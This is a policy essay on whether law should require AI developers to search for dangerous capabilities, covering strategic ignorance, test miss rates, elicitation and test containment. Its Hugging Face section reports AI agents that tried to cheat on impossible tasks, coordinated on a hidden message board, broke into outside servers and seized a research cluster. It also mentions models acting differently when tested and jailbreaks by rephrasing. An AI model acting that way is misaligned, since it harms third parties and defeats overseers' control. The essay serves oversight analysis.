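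The law gives buyers ten days to arrange an inspection at their own expense, although they can waive this right. So if the seller doesn't look, the buyer, who has the opposite interest, still can. A person who lives near a laboratory that is growing pathogens with Heron's advice has no such opportunity.

### Ignorance in the laboratory

Some people avoid inconvenient knowledge even when the law gives them no reason to. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave students a choice of $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split.

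Another group of students saw only their own payments. For half of the pairs, the stranger's payments were the same as before. For the other half they were swapped, so the option that paid the student $6 also paid the stranger $5 and was better for both. Students could click a button to find out which version they had, at no cost, but 44 percent didn't. When the selfish option did hurt the stranger, only 38 percent of students chose the fair one.

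Only 32 students made the choice in the version with the button, but others have repeated the experiment many times. Vu and colleagues (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in similar experiments. They found that 40 percent of participants avoided learning the consequences of their choices, and that generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they were simply told. People who chose to find out were more generous than those who were told without asking, which suggests that people who already cared were more likely to look.

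These experiments show that people can use ignorance as an excuse to themselves, and that a large minority choose it even when learning the truth is free. They can't show how a company behaves, because the stakes were a few dollars, the students had no colleagues to object, and nobody would find out later. On the other hand, a company may have lawyers advising it not to look, which the students did not.

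### What developers write down

A company can also limit what it knows by limiting what its staff put in writing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that companies in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep those records. They quote a business guide's warning about an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault. The engineer means to help, but the email may later appear in court.

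Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about the Ford Pinto. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California motorway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and severely burning a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld in 1981.

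The punitive damages against Ford in the Pinto case were for selling the car after crash tests had shown the problem with its fuel tank. A company that tested and then moved the tank would have had little to fear from its records. A cautious lawyer might still conclude that Ford should have run fewer tests, or at least written less about them, but the case would deter testing mainly at companies that expect to ignore the results.

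Casper and colleagues support their claim with general legal advice and a car case, not with examples of AI developers destroying or avoiding records. Their claim is therefore an inference about companies with similar lawyers, though a reasonable one. If a Calder engineer asked whether to write up the router exploit and a company lawyer suggested a phone call instead, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

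Casper and colleagues propose requiring every developer to assess its models and keep documents that regulators and courts can inspect. A company could then no longer protect itself by having little on file, because a missing document would itself be a problem. Courts could also compare developers' records. Casper and colleagues accept that such records might lead to stricter rules or more lawsuits, but reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people to act.

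#### What SB 53 might discourage

California's SB 53 gives developers less reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities than a pure disclosure law would, because large developers must publish frameworks and summaries even if they know of no such capabilities.

The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may discourage some candour, though. An executive who speculates on a podcast about what the next model might do takes a small legal risk, which they could avoid by not discussing the subject. Because the law still requires the main documents, and protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, the public would probably lose some informal comments but keep the formal reports.

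The effect on the frameworks seems more serious. Because the law makes a developer's promises enforceable, Calder's lawyers would have good reason to remove a promise to run a 50-million-token test, even if the engineers intended to keep it. The engineers might still run the longer test, or they might skip it when they were busy because nothing required it.

Publishing a list of tests exposes the gaps in it. But an admission that Calder did not look for a capability hurts it only if customers, officials or courts treat the admission as bad news. Otherwise, Calder can use ignorance as an excuse, as firms can in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

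### Why developers test anyway

Leading AI developers test for dangerous capabilities even where no law requires it, so ignorance is not always in their interest.

Developers test for dangerous capabilities partly for commercial reasons. The results guide a company's research and help it sell the same abilities for useful purposes. Large customers also ask about safety before they buy.

Staff can also press a developer to look for dangerous capabilities. Many people who work on AI safety took the job because they worry about these dangers, and they could resign or talk to a journalist if their managers cancelled a test because they feared the result. A chemical company that decided not to test a solvent on mice in the 1950s faced no such pressure from its staff.

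AI developers also can't stay ignorant of a product's dangers for as long as chemical companies can. The harm from a chemical may take decades to appear, after the managers who skipped the tests have retired. When a developer releases a model, thousands of users begin probing it the same day, and a government institute may publish its own results within days. A company that chose not to look could soon learn about its model from the news and have to explain why outsiders knew more about it than its own testers did.

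These pressures make it unlikely that a disclosure rule would stop a leading developer from testing altogether, but they are less effective at ensuring that it runs any particular test. In the worked example, the rule changed Calder's behaviour when testing was worth a little to it for other reasons, but not a lot. A long run against a mock network has obvious commercial value, whereas a months-long trial of whether novices can follow Heron's advice on growing a virus is expensive and does not help sell anything. If a disclosure rule discourages any tests, it will probably discourage ones like this trial, which include some of the most important.

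The pressures are also weaker at companies that have little or no safety staff, sell little to cautious customers, or care less about their reputation. And a company can avoid finding out about a capability without anyone noticing. A manager who wants to avoid a bad result can limit a test without cancelling it, by capping it at 2 million tokens and citing the budget, or can schedule it for after the launch. An outsider who read Calder's logs could not tell whether it had limited its testing to save money, to save time or to avoid a bad result.

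Comparing what developers tested before and after SB 53 would provide better evidence than any of this. But the law has been in force for less than a year, and models and tests have changed so much in that time that it would be hard to attribute any difference to the law.

### Wilful blindness

American law already has a doctrine against people who avoid knowledge on purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, had an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer found no infringement, and Pentalpha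 sold the fryers to American companies.

Pentalpha could be liable for encouraging those companies to infringe the patent only if it knew they were infringing. It argued that it hadn't known of the patent. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that wilful blindness counted as knowledge and that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court said that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

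A developer could behave much as Pentalpha did. Suppose Calder's managers were nearly sure that Heron could take over a network, and they hired an outside evaluator without telling it that the copy it received would refuse to discuss hacking. A court could treat Calder as if it knew of the capability, and a rule requiring it to disclose known capabilities would then apply.

Most strategic ignorance would fall short of that. In the worked example, Calder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Heron has the capability. That is far more than enough to justify a test, but it is not a high probability. A more suspicious developer might meet that condition but not the other, because leaving a test undone is not obviously a deliberate action. Ordering engineers to stop a run just before it succeeds would be a deliberate action, but setting a low token limit in January, before anyone knew how Heron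 would perform, probably would not.

The conditions are also hard to prove because they concern what people at the company believed and why they acted. The best evidence would be emails of the kind that lawyers advise against writing. The belief and the decision may also belong to different people, for instance if an engineer suspects the capability while a manager who has never spoken to her sets the budget.

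Even a successful case would produce no information about the model. The court could punish Calder as though Calder had known what Heron could do, but there would be no results to disclose, because nobody had tested the model.

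## Whether a required search would find what matters

A duty to search would at least produce test results, but most tests would probably find nothing. That can happen because the model lacks the capability or because the test missed it, so the value of the duty depends on how often tests miss capabilities that models have.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Heron has a certain dangerous capability, and that each test catches the capability half the time if it is there and never raises a false alarm. Of 8,000 models in Heron's position, 400 would have the capability. One test would catch 200 of them, leaving 7,800 models with a clean result. Of those, 200 would be dangerous, so a model with one clean result has about a 2.6 percent chance of being dangerous. A second clean result lowers that chance to 1.3 percent (100 of 7,700 models), and a third lowers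 it to 0.65 percent (50 of 7,650).

In general, if *p* is the starting chance and *m* is the share of dangerous models that each test misses, the chance that remains after *n* clean results is:

*p* × *m*ⁿ / (*p* × *m*ⁿ + 1 − *p*)

One good test can be more informative than several mediocre ones. A clean result from a single test that caught the capability nine times in ten would leave a 0.5 percent chance that it was present, lower than after clean results from three tests that each caught it half the time. Clean results are also less reassuring when there was already reason for suspicion. If the evidence in Heron's logs had implied a 50 percent chance of the capability, clean results from those three tests would still leave an 11 percent chance.

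The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding a dangerous capability, which is often untrue when the same team runs the tests with the same tools. If Heron needs 40 million tokens to take over a network, tests that stop at 2 million will miss this capability, however many are run.

Real tests probably share some of their faults but not all. Suppose that in 40 percent of the dangerous models, a shared fault such as a low token limit hides the capability from every test, while each test catches five in six of the rest. Each test then still catches half of the dangerous models overall, but repeating it achieves much less:

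| Clean results | Tests miss independently | Tests share some faults | Tests all miss the same models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Two | 1.3% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Three | 0.65% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

If the tests share some faults, even a thousand clean results would leave the chance of a dangerous capability at about 2.1 percent. An official who read three clean reports and assumed the tests were independent would estimate that chance at less than a third of its true value.

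These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To measure how often a test misses a capability, someone has to find the missed capabilities another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society, concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

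### How tests miss a capability

#### Weak elicitation

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that testers who report what a model can do without saying how they elicited it are really describing their test set-up. It cites METR's work on certain long tasks, where better elicitation changed the results much more than switching to another version of the model did.

Outsiders with better tools can add to a developer's own tests, as a case from August 2025 shows. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 did about as well as an earlier model, o3, on capture-the-flag exercises and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI concluded that the model fell below its threshold for high cyber risk. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, then ran GPT-5 in its own system, with specialised tools, teams of agents and a central coordinator. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling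 Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the system's pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmarks was 79 percent with GPT-5, up from 55 percent with a combination of Anthropic and Google models. With GPT-5, the system also broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time.

XBOW had a product to promote, and its figures compare GPT-5 with other companies' models, not with o3. They also don't show that GPT-5 crossed OpenAI's threshold, and de Moor and Ziegler say they are not disputing the company's assessment. OpenAI had warned that its scores were probably lower bounds, because better software around the model could raise them substantially. Still, the case shows that a developer's score can fall far short of what a well-equipped user gets.

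An outside evaluator may miss the same capabilities as the developer. Irregular, a security firm that evaluated GPT-5 with OpenAI, also found that the model fell short of being a dependable tool for cyberattacks. If neither tester has tools like XBOW's, the second clean result adds little evidence to the first.

Low token limits hide some capabilities more than others. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a task would take a skilled person, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these include serious attacks. Mythos Preview was still improving when AISI stopped its simulated attacks at 100 million tokens. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving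 within its usual token limit.

#### Testing a model that refuses

When a model refuses a request, testers may miss an ability that users can still reach by getting around the refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to do this. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

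*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that developers should test each model both with and without its safeguards. It found that companies rarely did. Google tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities, even though customers could easily remove the safeguards by training the model further on data of their choice. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the model kept refusing requests. Independent evaluators also mostly tested safeguarded versions, possibly because they could not get any others. OpenAI, however, published results for both versions of o1.

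In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the same researchers showed that refusals can hide much of what a model knows. They asked four models, all since superseded, questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were too mild to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70 to 75 percent right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 percent. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other three with fewer than 15 percent.

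A tester who sent only the dangerous requests would have rated o1 about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 did much better on the chemistry. Correct answers don't prove that a model could help anyone make a weapon, but someone who tested only the refusing version would have had no reason to ask whether it could.

#### Tests that are too easy

If Heron fails a written exam in virology, it probably can't guide a novice through laboratory work. If it passes, Calder can say that an exam is much easier than the real task. Unless Calder has a harder test ready, it will report that it found no proof of danger.

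Google concluded in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of Google's critical capability levels. The company's published results on chemistry and biology compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the experts' scores. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

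Google may still have been right, because doing well on written tests is different from helping a novice in the lab. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on this distinction. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. But making an explosive is not the same as growing a virus, so the example does not settle whether the distinction matters for biological weapons.

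An easy test can also hide progress. When OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on troubleshooting virology experiments, it asked them to pick a single correct answer to each question, and both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later required both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI ran the easier version.

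#### Abilities added after the test

A developer's test results may no longer hold after customers train the model further or give it new tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models trained further to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions. This shows that later training can change a model in ways standard tests don't detect, though these errors are not dangerous capabilities.

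#### Hazards nobody thought of

A developer can run every test on its list correctly and miss a hazard that the list omits. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to show that a new version of GPT-4o was excessively sycophantic. The model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm, and OpenAI withdrew it. Sycophancy is a tendency rather than a capability, but a list of dangerous capabilities can also omit a hazard.

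Users may notice a hazard such as emotional dependence long before anyone else writes about it. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an analysis of an online forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press covered it.

Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which makes a clean result harder to trust.

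No developer in these cases ruled out a catastrophic capability that an outsider then demonstrated. The developers' tests understated how good a model was, or missed a different kind of harm. This is mildly reassuring, but these cases can't include misses that nobody has discovered yet.

### Whether published tests support the conclusions

A regulator who received Calder's report would have to decide whether the tests justified Calder's conclusions. Published reports from the leading developers often make that hard to judge.

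Reed and colleagues examined how the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. They used a checklist from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which sets out what an outside expert needs to know about such a test. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and the companies could comment before the researchers settled the results. For its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. None of the reports gave full details of how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, an example question, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

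*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) makes the harsher criticism that companies reported high scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, especially in biology and hacking, but usually didn't explain why a model with those scores was safe. For example, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* describes four biology tests of o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and on the others it matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI still said its models were only on the cusp of helping novices create biological threats, without explaining why it thought they couldn't already do so.

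Stein-Perlman's complaint is about the reasoning in the reports, so it doesn't show that the models were dangerous. In a comment under the article, Stein-Perlman also wondered whether dangerous capability tests matter much.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a later post by the same author, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all moved from saying that their models lack dangerous biological capabilities to saying that their most powerful ones might have them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for that level of capability anyway. With safeguards in place, safety depends less on whether the tests missed something and more on whether the safeguards work, which a search for capabilities can't establish.

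### Box-ticking or better tests

#### What Calder could get away with

A law can more easily require a developer to document its tests than to try hard to find dangerous capabilities. Even prosecutors with a duty to be objective sometimes aren't, and a developer with a product to sell would have less reason to be. Calder could meet every reporting requirement by fully documenting its 2-million-token test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a report can satisfy its checklist even if the tests are highly flawed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting results, warns of a related danger, "safetywashing," in which developers present complete paperwork as evidence of a rigorous test.

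An expert could still spot the low limit from complete paperwork, but the law would do more if it required something Calder could only produce through a real search. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a model's performance across a range of computing budgets instead of at one fixed limit. A regulator could require Calder to keep raising the limit until Heron's score levelled off or the run reached a set maximum. AISI is already working on "minimum informative budgets", which would show how long a test has to be before a failure is meaningful evidence that the model lacks a capability.

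Even a score that levels off may only reflect a poor set-up, since extra tokens don't help a model that lacks the right tools. The regulator would therefore also have to ask for tests of a version without safeguards, using tools at least as good as a capable attacker's. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) suggests matching the duty to how much control the developer will keep over the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep watching what users get out of it, but one that lets people download its model has to do its elicitation testing before release.

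#### When a poor test does harm

When a poor test finds no dangerous capability, the result can increase the danger if people become less careful because of it, even though it never makes the model more likely to have the capability.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and safeguards prevent 90% of the harm. If developers put safeguards on every model, the remaining danger equals that of 5 unguarded dangerous models. If they instead run a test that catches half of the dangerous models, and put safeguards only on those, the 25 they catch are as dangerous as 2.5 unguarded models. Adding the 25 they miss brings the total to 27.5, which is 5.5 times the danger that remains when every model has safeguards.

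If developers would otherwise have used no safeguards, the total without the test would have been 50, and the same test would have cut the danger almost in half.

Whether a poor test is worse than none depends on what a developer would have done without it. In biology, where the leading companies now add safeguards as a precaution, a law that let them drop those safeguards after one clean result could do damage. But for a developer that would have released its model without safeguards, a mediocre required test would be an improvement. A legislature could get most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm by treating a positive result as a reason to act, without treating a clean one as permission to relax precautions.

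Imperfect tests can prompt action. After tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an early warning about cyberattacks, Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, although it had concluded that the model was below Google's thresholds for critical capabilities.

#### Who would pay for better tests

People build better tests when they want to know the result. After GPT-4o's problems with sycophancy, OpenAI built a measure of it and used it in training. On that measure, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In security, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes newer tests that Irregular ran in collaboration with OpenAI. The model has to attack real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no hint about where to look. This is much closer to what an attacker faces than a capture-the-flag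 exercise is.

No law made OpenAI do either of these things, so they show that attention and money improve tests, but not that a legal duty would bring that attention and money. A duty would create demand for tests, but many developers would buy the cheapest one the regulator accepted. Waiting for the science to mature, as some supporters of disclosure prefer, avoids writing a bad standard into law, but it leaves the better tests to companies that already want them.

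A duty to search could also show how often tests miss dangerous capabilities. If developers had to keep each model and a full record of its tests, a regulator could retest last year's models with this year's tools and count the capabilities that the first tests missed. That would replace the invented 50 percent with a measured rate, at least for known hazards. It would also show whether different testers tended to miss the same things. Such evidence now comes mainly from scattered discoveries by companies and researchers who happened to look.

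A required search would work better for some dangers than for others. A tester can confirm within hours that a model has taken over a mock network, and can repeat the attack with other tools and larger budgets, so a serious search has a good chance of finding what Heron can do in such attacks. Testing whether Heron could help a novice grow a virus takes months of laboratory work with a harmless substitute, and after each trial people can still dispute how much the results show about a dangerous virus. A regulator should be much less reassured by a clean result on the virus test, even if Calder has done everything the law required.

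## What a search costs, what harm it can do and where it should stop

More and longer tests would reveal more of what Heron can do, but they cost money, and testing a dangerous ability can itself cause harm. A law that requires a search must therefore also specify how developers should run it and when they have searched enough.

### The price of a test

Developers seldom publish what their capability evaluations cost, so the available figures come from related work. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, ran AI agents 21,730 times on tasks such as coding and customer service for about $40,000. Closer study costs more. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. This was an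 investigation of one incident, not a capability evaluation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

A large developer can probably afford the computing time for a search. If a million tokens cost $10, a run of 2 million tokens costs $20 and a run of 50 million costs $500. Calder could make a hundred of the longer runs for $50,000. Skilled staff are scarcer, and a biology trial needs a laboratory, supervisors and months of novices' time.

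Delaying a release may cost more than the tests. If Calder expects Heron to earn $3 million a day, holding it back for three weeks postpones $63 million of revenue. Calder would eventually collect most of that, unless a competitor launched first and kept the customers. Calder could avoid much of the delay by testing while Heron was still in training.

#### Smaller and open-weight developers

A $20 million search would cost 0.1 percent of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, 4 percent for one at SB 53's threshold of $500 million, and all of it for a start-up that brings in $20 million. Exempting small companies would solve that problem, but a pathogen made with help from a start-up's model would be just as dangerous as one made with help from a large company's model.

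Companies that let people download their models earn little directly from the downloads, yet they need to search most thoroughly because they can't withdraw a model once it is released.

A legislature could pay for such tests from public money or a levy on the largest developers. It could also let a company that adapts someone else's model rely on the original tests and test only for capabilities its own changes might have added. For the few most dangerous capabilities, either would be better than exempting a developer, since it would lower that developer's costs and the model would still be tested.

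### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a search for dangerous capabilities harmed an uninvolved company. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to build a working attack from a given software flaw and use it to retrieve a hidden flag. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI meant each agent (a running copy of a model, equipped with tools) to work alone and without internet access.

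The test's creators had accidentally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw did not allow a break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 198 tasks out of 898 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks kept going and started looking for ways to cheat.

According to METR, about 1,200 agents found a message board that one of them had set up inside OpenAI's systems on 8 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but their messages show that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn more about the scoring. The program did not check how the agents had got the flags, so the attack did not raise their scores.

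Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Over the following days, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some agents had written that the attack was wrong and declined to take part. Others recognised that it was outside their task but joined in anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give.

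#### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing OpenAI's internal systems, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July agents caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the damage and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the managers leading the response had not realised that the agents were communicating with one another.

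Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could really do. It had also left its monitoring system off during these evaluations, though it didn't need to. The system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

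METR confirms the scale of the attack and how the agents behaved, but the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, could redact non-public information, and excluded its own response from the investigation. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the enormous records. OpenAI had little reason to invent its own failures, though it could have understated them.

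More than one company has had this problem. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by outsiders.

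### A duty to contain the test

A good search for dangerous capabilities takes a model with few safeguards and gives it capable tools, a large budget and hard tasks. ExploitGym did all of this, and the same conditions made its agents dangerous. If a legislature required Calder to run Heron for 50 million tokens without safeguards but didn't specify where, the search could cause the kind of accident the legislature was trying to prevent.

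Developers can contain a model better without making the search worse. A safeguard that makes Heron refuse to attack a network hides its ability to do so, but a monitor that watches the attack and alerts an engineer does not. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

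The July failures suggest what a legal duty to contain tests might include. Developers would have to:

- test the isolation of the environment before putting a dangerous model into it
- monitor every run with a system that the model cannot alter
- name someone on duty who can stop a run, and require a written reason for continuing after a serious alert
- tell anyone outside the company who may have been harmed, as soon as there is reason to suspect it

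Calder's engineers should also be able to let Heron give up. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying ever riskier ways to finish. But an agent that gives up too early produces a false negative, so evaluators would need to check whether the task was impossible.

This would make searches more expensive, and some small developers could not build a secure enough environment. A shared facility, run by a government institute or a licensed company, would suit them better than permission to test with weaker controls.

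Refusing to test would not have removed the danger. The first message board appeared in training, before the ExploitGym runs, and an attacker who stole the research model would have run it without containment. The incident supports regulating how developers search more strongly than it supports letting them search less.

#### California's suit

Legal consequences followed quickly. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

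California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state argues that this makes the company a public nuisance and that its promises about safety amounted to unfair competition. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. It also wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied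 that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published.

No court has ruled on these claims. One of them criticises OpenAI for removing protections from its models while experimenting with them, which developers have to do to find out what a model can do. If a court treated that as unlawful in itself, a duty to search could require Calder to test Heron in a way the law forbids. A ruling based only on the flawed environment and the missing oversight would avoid this conflict.

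#### Europe's research exemption

The European inquiries concern a similar gap. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of the investigation. Stanciuc writes that by early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings that could open that month or slip to January. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies.

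The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover either incident. Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc cites, think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The agents did reach the real world, but that phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory and fits an accidental escape poorly.

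If the lawyers are right, the Act requires OpenAI to test the models it sells but doesn't regulate how safely the company runs tests before release. The research model behind most of the attack was never going to be sold. To avoid the argument, a legislature could keep the exemption for harmless research but remove it for tests of listed dangerous capabilities.

### When the answer is dangerous

A contained test can still produce dangerous knowledge. In 2021 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, tested whether their drug-discovery software could be misused to find poisons. In less than six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted would be more toxic. The scientists published an account of the exercise but not the molecules. The test revealed a risk that policymakers needed to know about, but it also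 created a file that would be dangerous if it leaked.

A test of Heron's biology capabilities could leave Calder with a similar file. Publishing the result creates a second risk, because criminals could learn which model to try from an announcement that Heron can guide a novice through a difficult step. From a full description of the elicitation, they would also learn how to get that help.

Secrecy has drawbacks too, since nobody can judge a test from its conclusion alone. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving sensitive details about internal models to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. Calder could likewise publish which hazard it tested for, how long the runs lasted and what it concluded, and show the prompts and answers to a regulator. For biological weapons, the law should also let Calder stop testing once it has enough evidence to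 justify the strongest safeguards. Finding out exactly how much Heron could help a terrorist would add risk without changing what Calder had to do.

### All reasonable lines of inquiry

In English law, a code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires investigators to pursue "all reasonable lines of inquiry", whether these point towards or away from the suspect. How far they must go depends on what is reasonable in the circumstances. The code gives the example of material on a computer, where the investigator decides which parts to look into and how.

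Liam Allan's case tested this duty. He was a 22-year-old student in London who faced twelve charges of rape and sexual assault and spent almost two years on bail. The police had a copy of the complainant's phone data, with about 40,000 messages, but the defence did not receive it. Just before the trial in December 2017, a new prosecution barrister insisted on handing it over. Allan's barrister read the messages and found some that badly undermined the accusation, and the prosecution dropped the case. A review by the police and prosecutors blamed errors and a lack of challenge, and found no deliberate concealment.

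The code already covered those messages, so a better-worded duty would not have helped Allan. He got help from one person with the authority to ask for the data and another with a reason to read it. Calder's unread logs need the same kind of review. A law can require someone outside the testing team to read them and ask why a run stopped while the score was still rising.

After the case collapsed, the police overcorrected. In 2019 forces introduced a form asking complainants to hand over their phones, and campaigners objected that it exposed victims' private lives to a general search. The police withdrew the form in 2020. That year the Court of Appeal held in *Bater-James* that investigators need a proper basis for examining a witness's phone and should first consider narrower steps, such as looking only at particular messages.

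Applied to AI, this standard would require Calder to extend the network test, because the logs show signs of danger and following them up would take little work. It would not require Calder to try every prompt in every language in case one works. But people could disagree about what is "reasonable" in many cases between those extremes, and a developer with a launch date will tend to decide the doubtful ones in its own favour.

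### When to stop

A calculation can narrow that argument. Each further test is worth running if it is likely to prevent more harm than it costs:

value of the next test = chance that the capability is there × share of cases the test catches × harm averted by finding it

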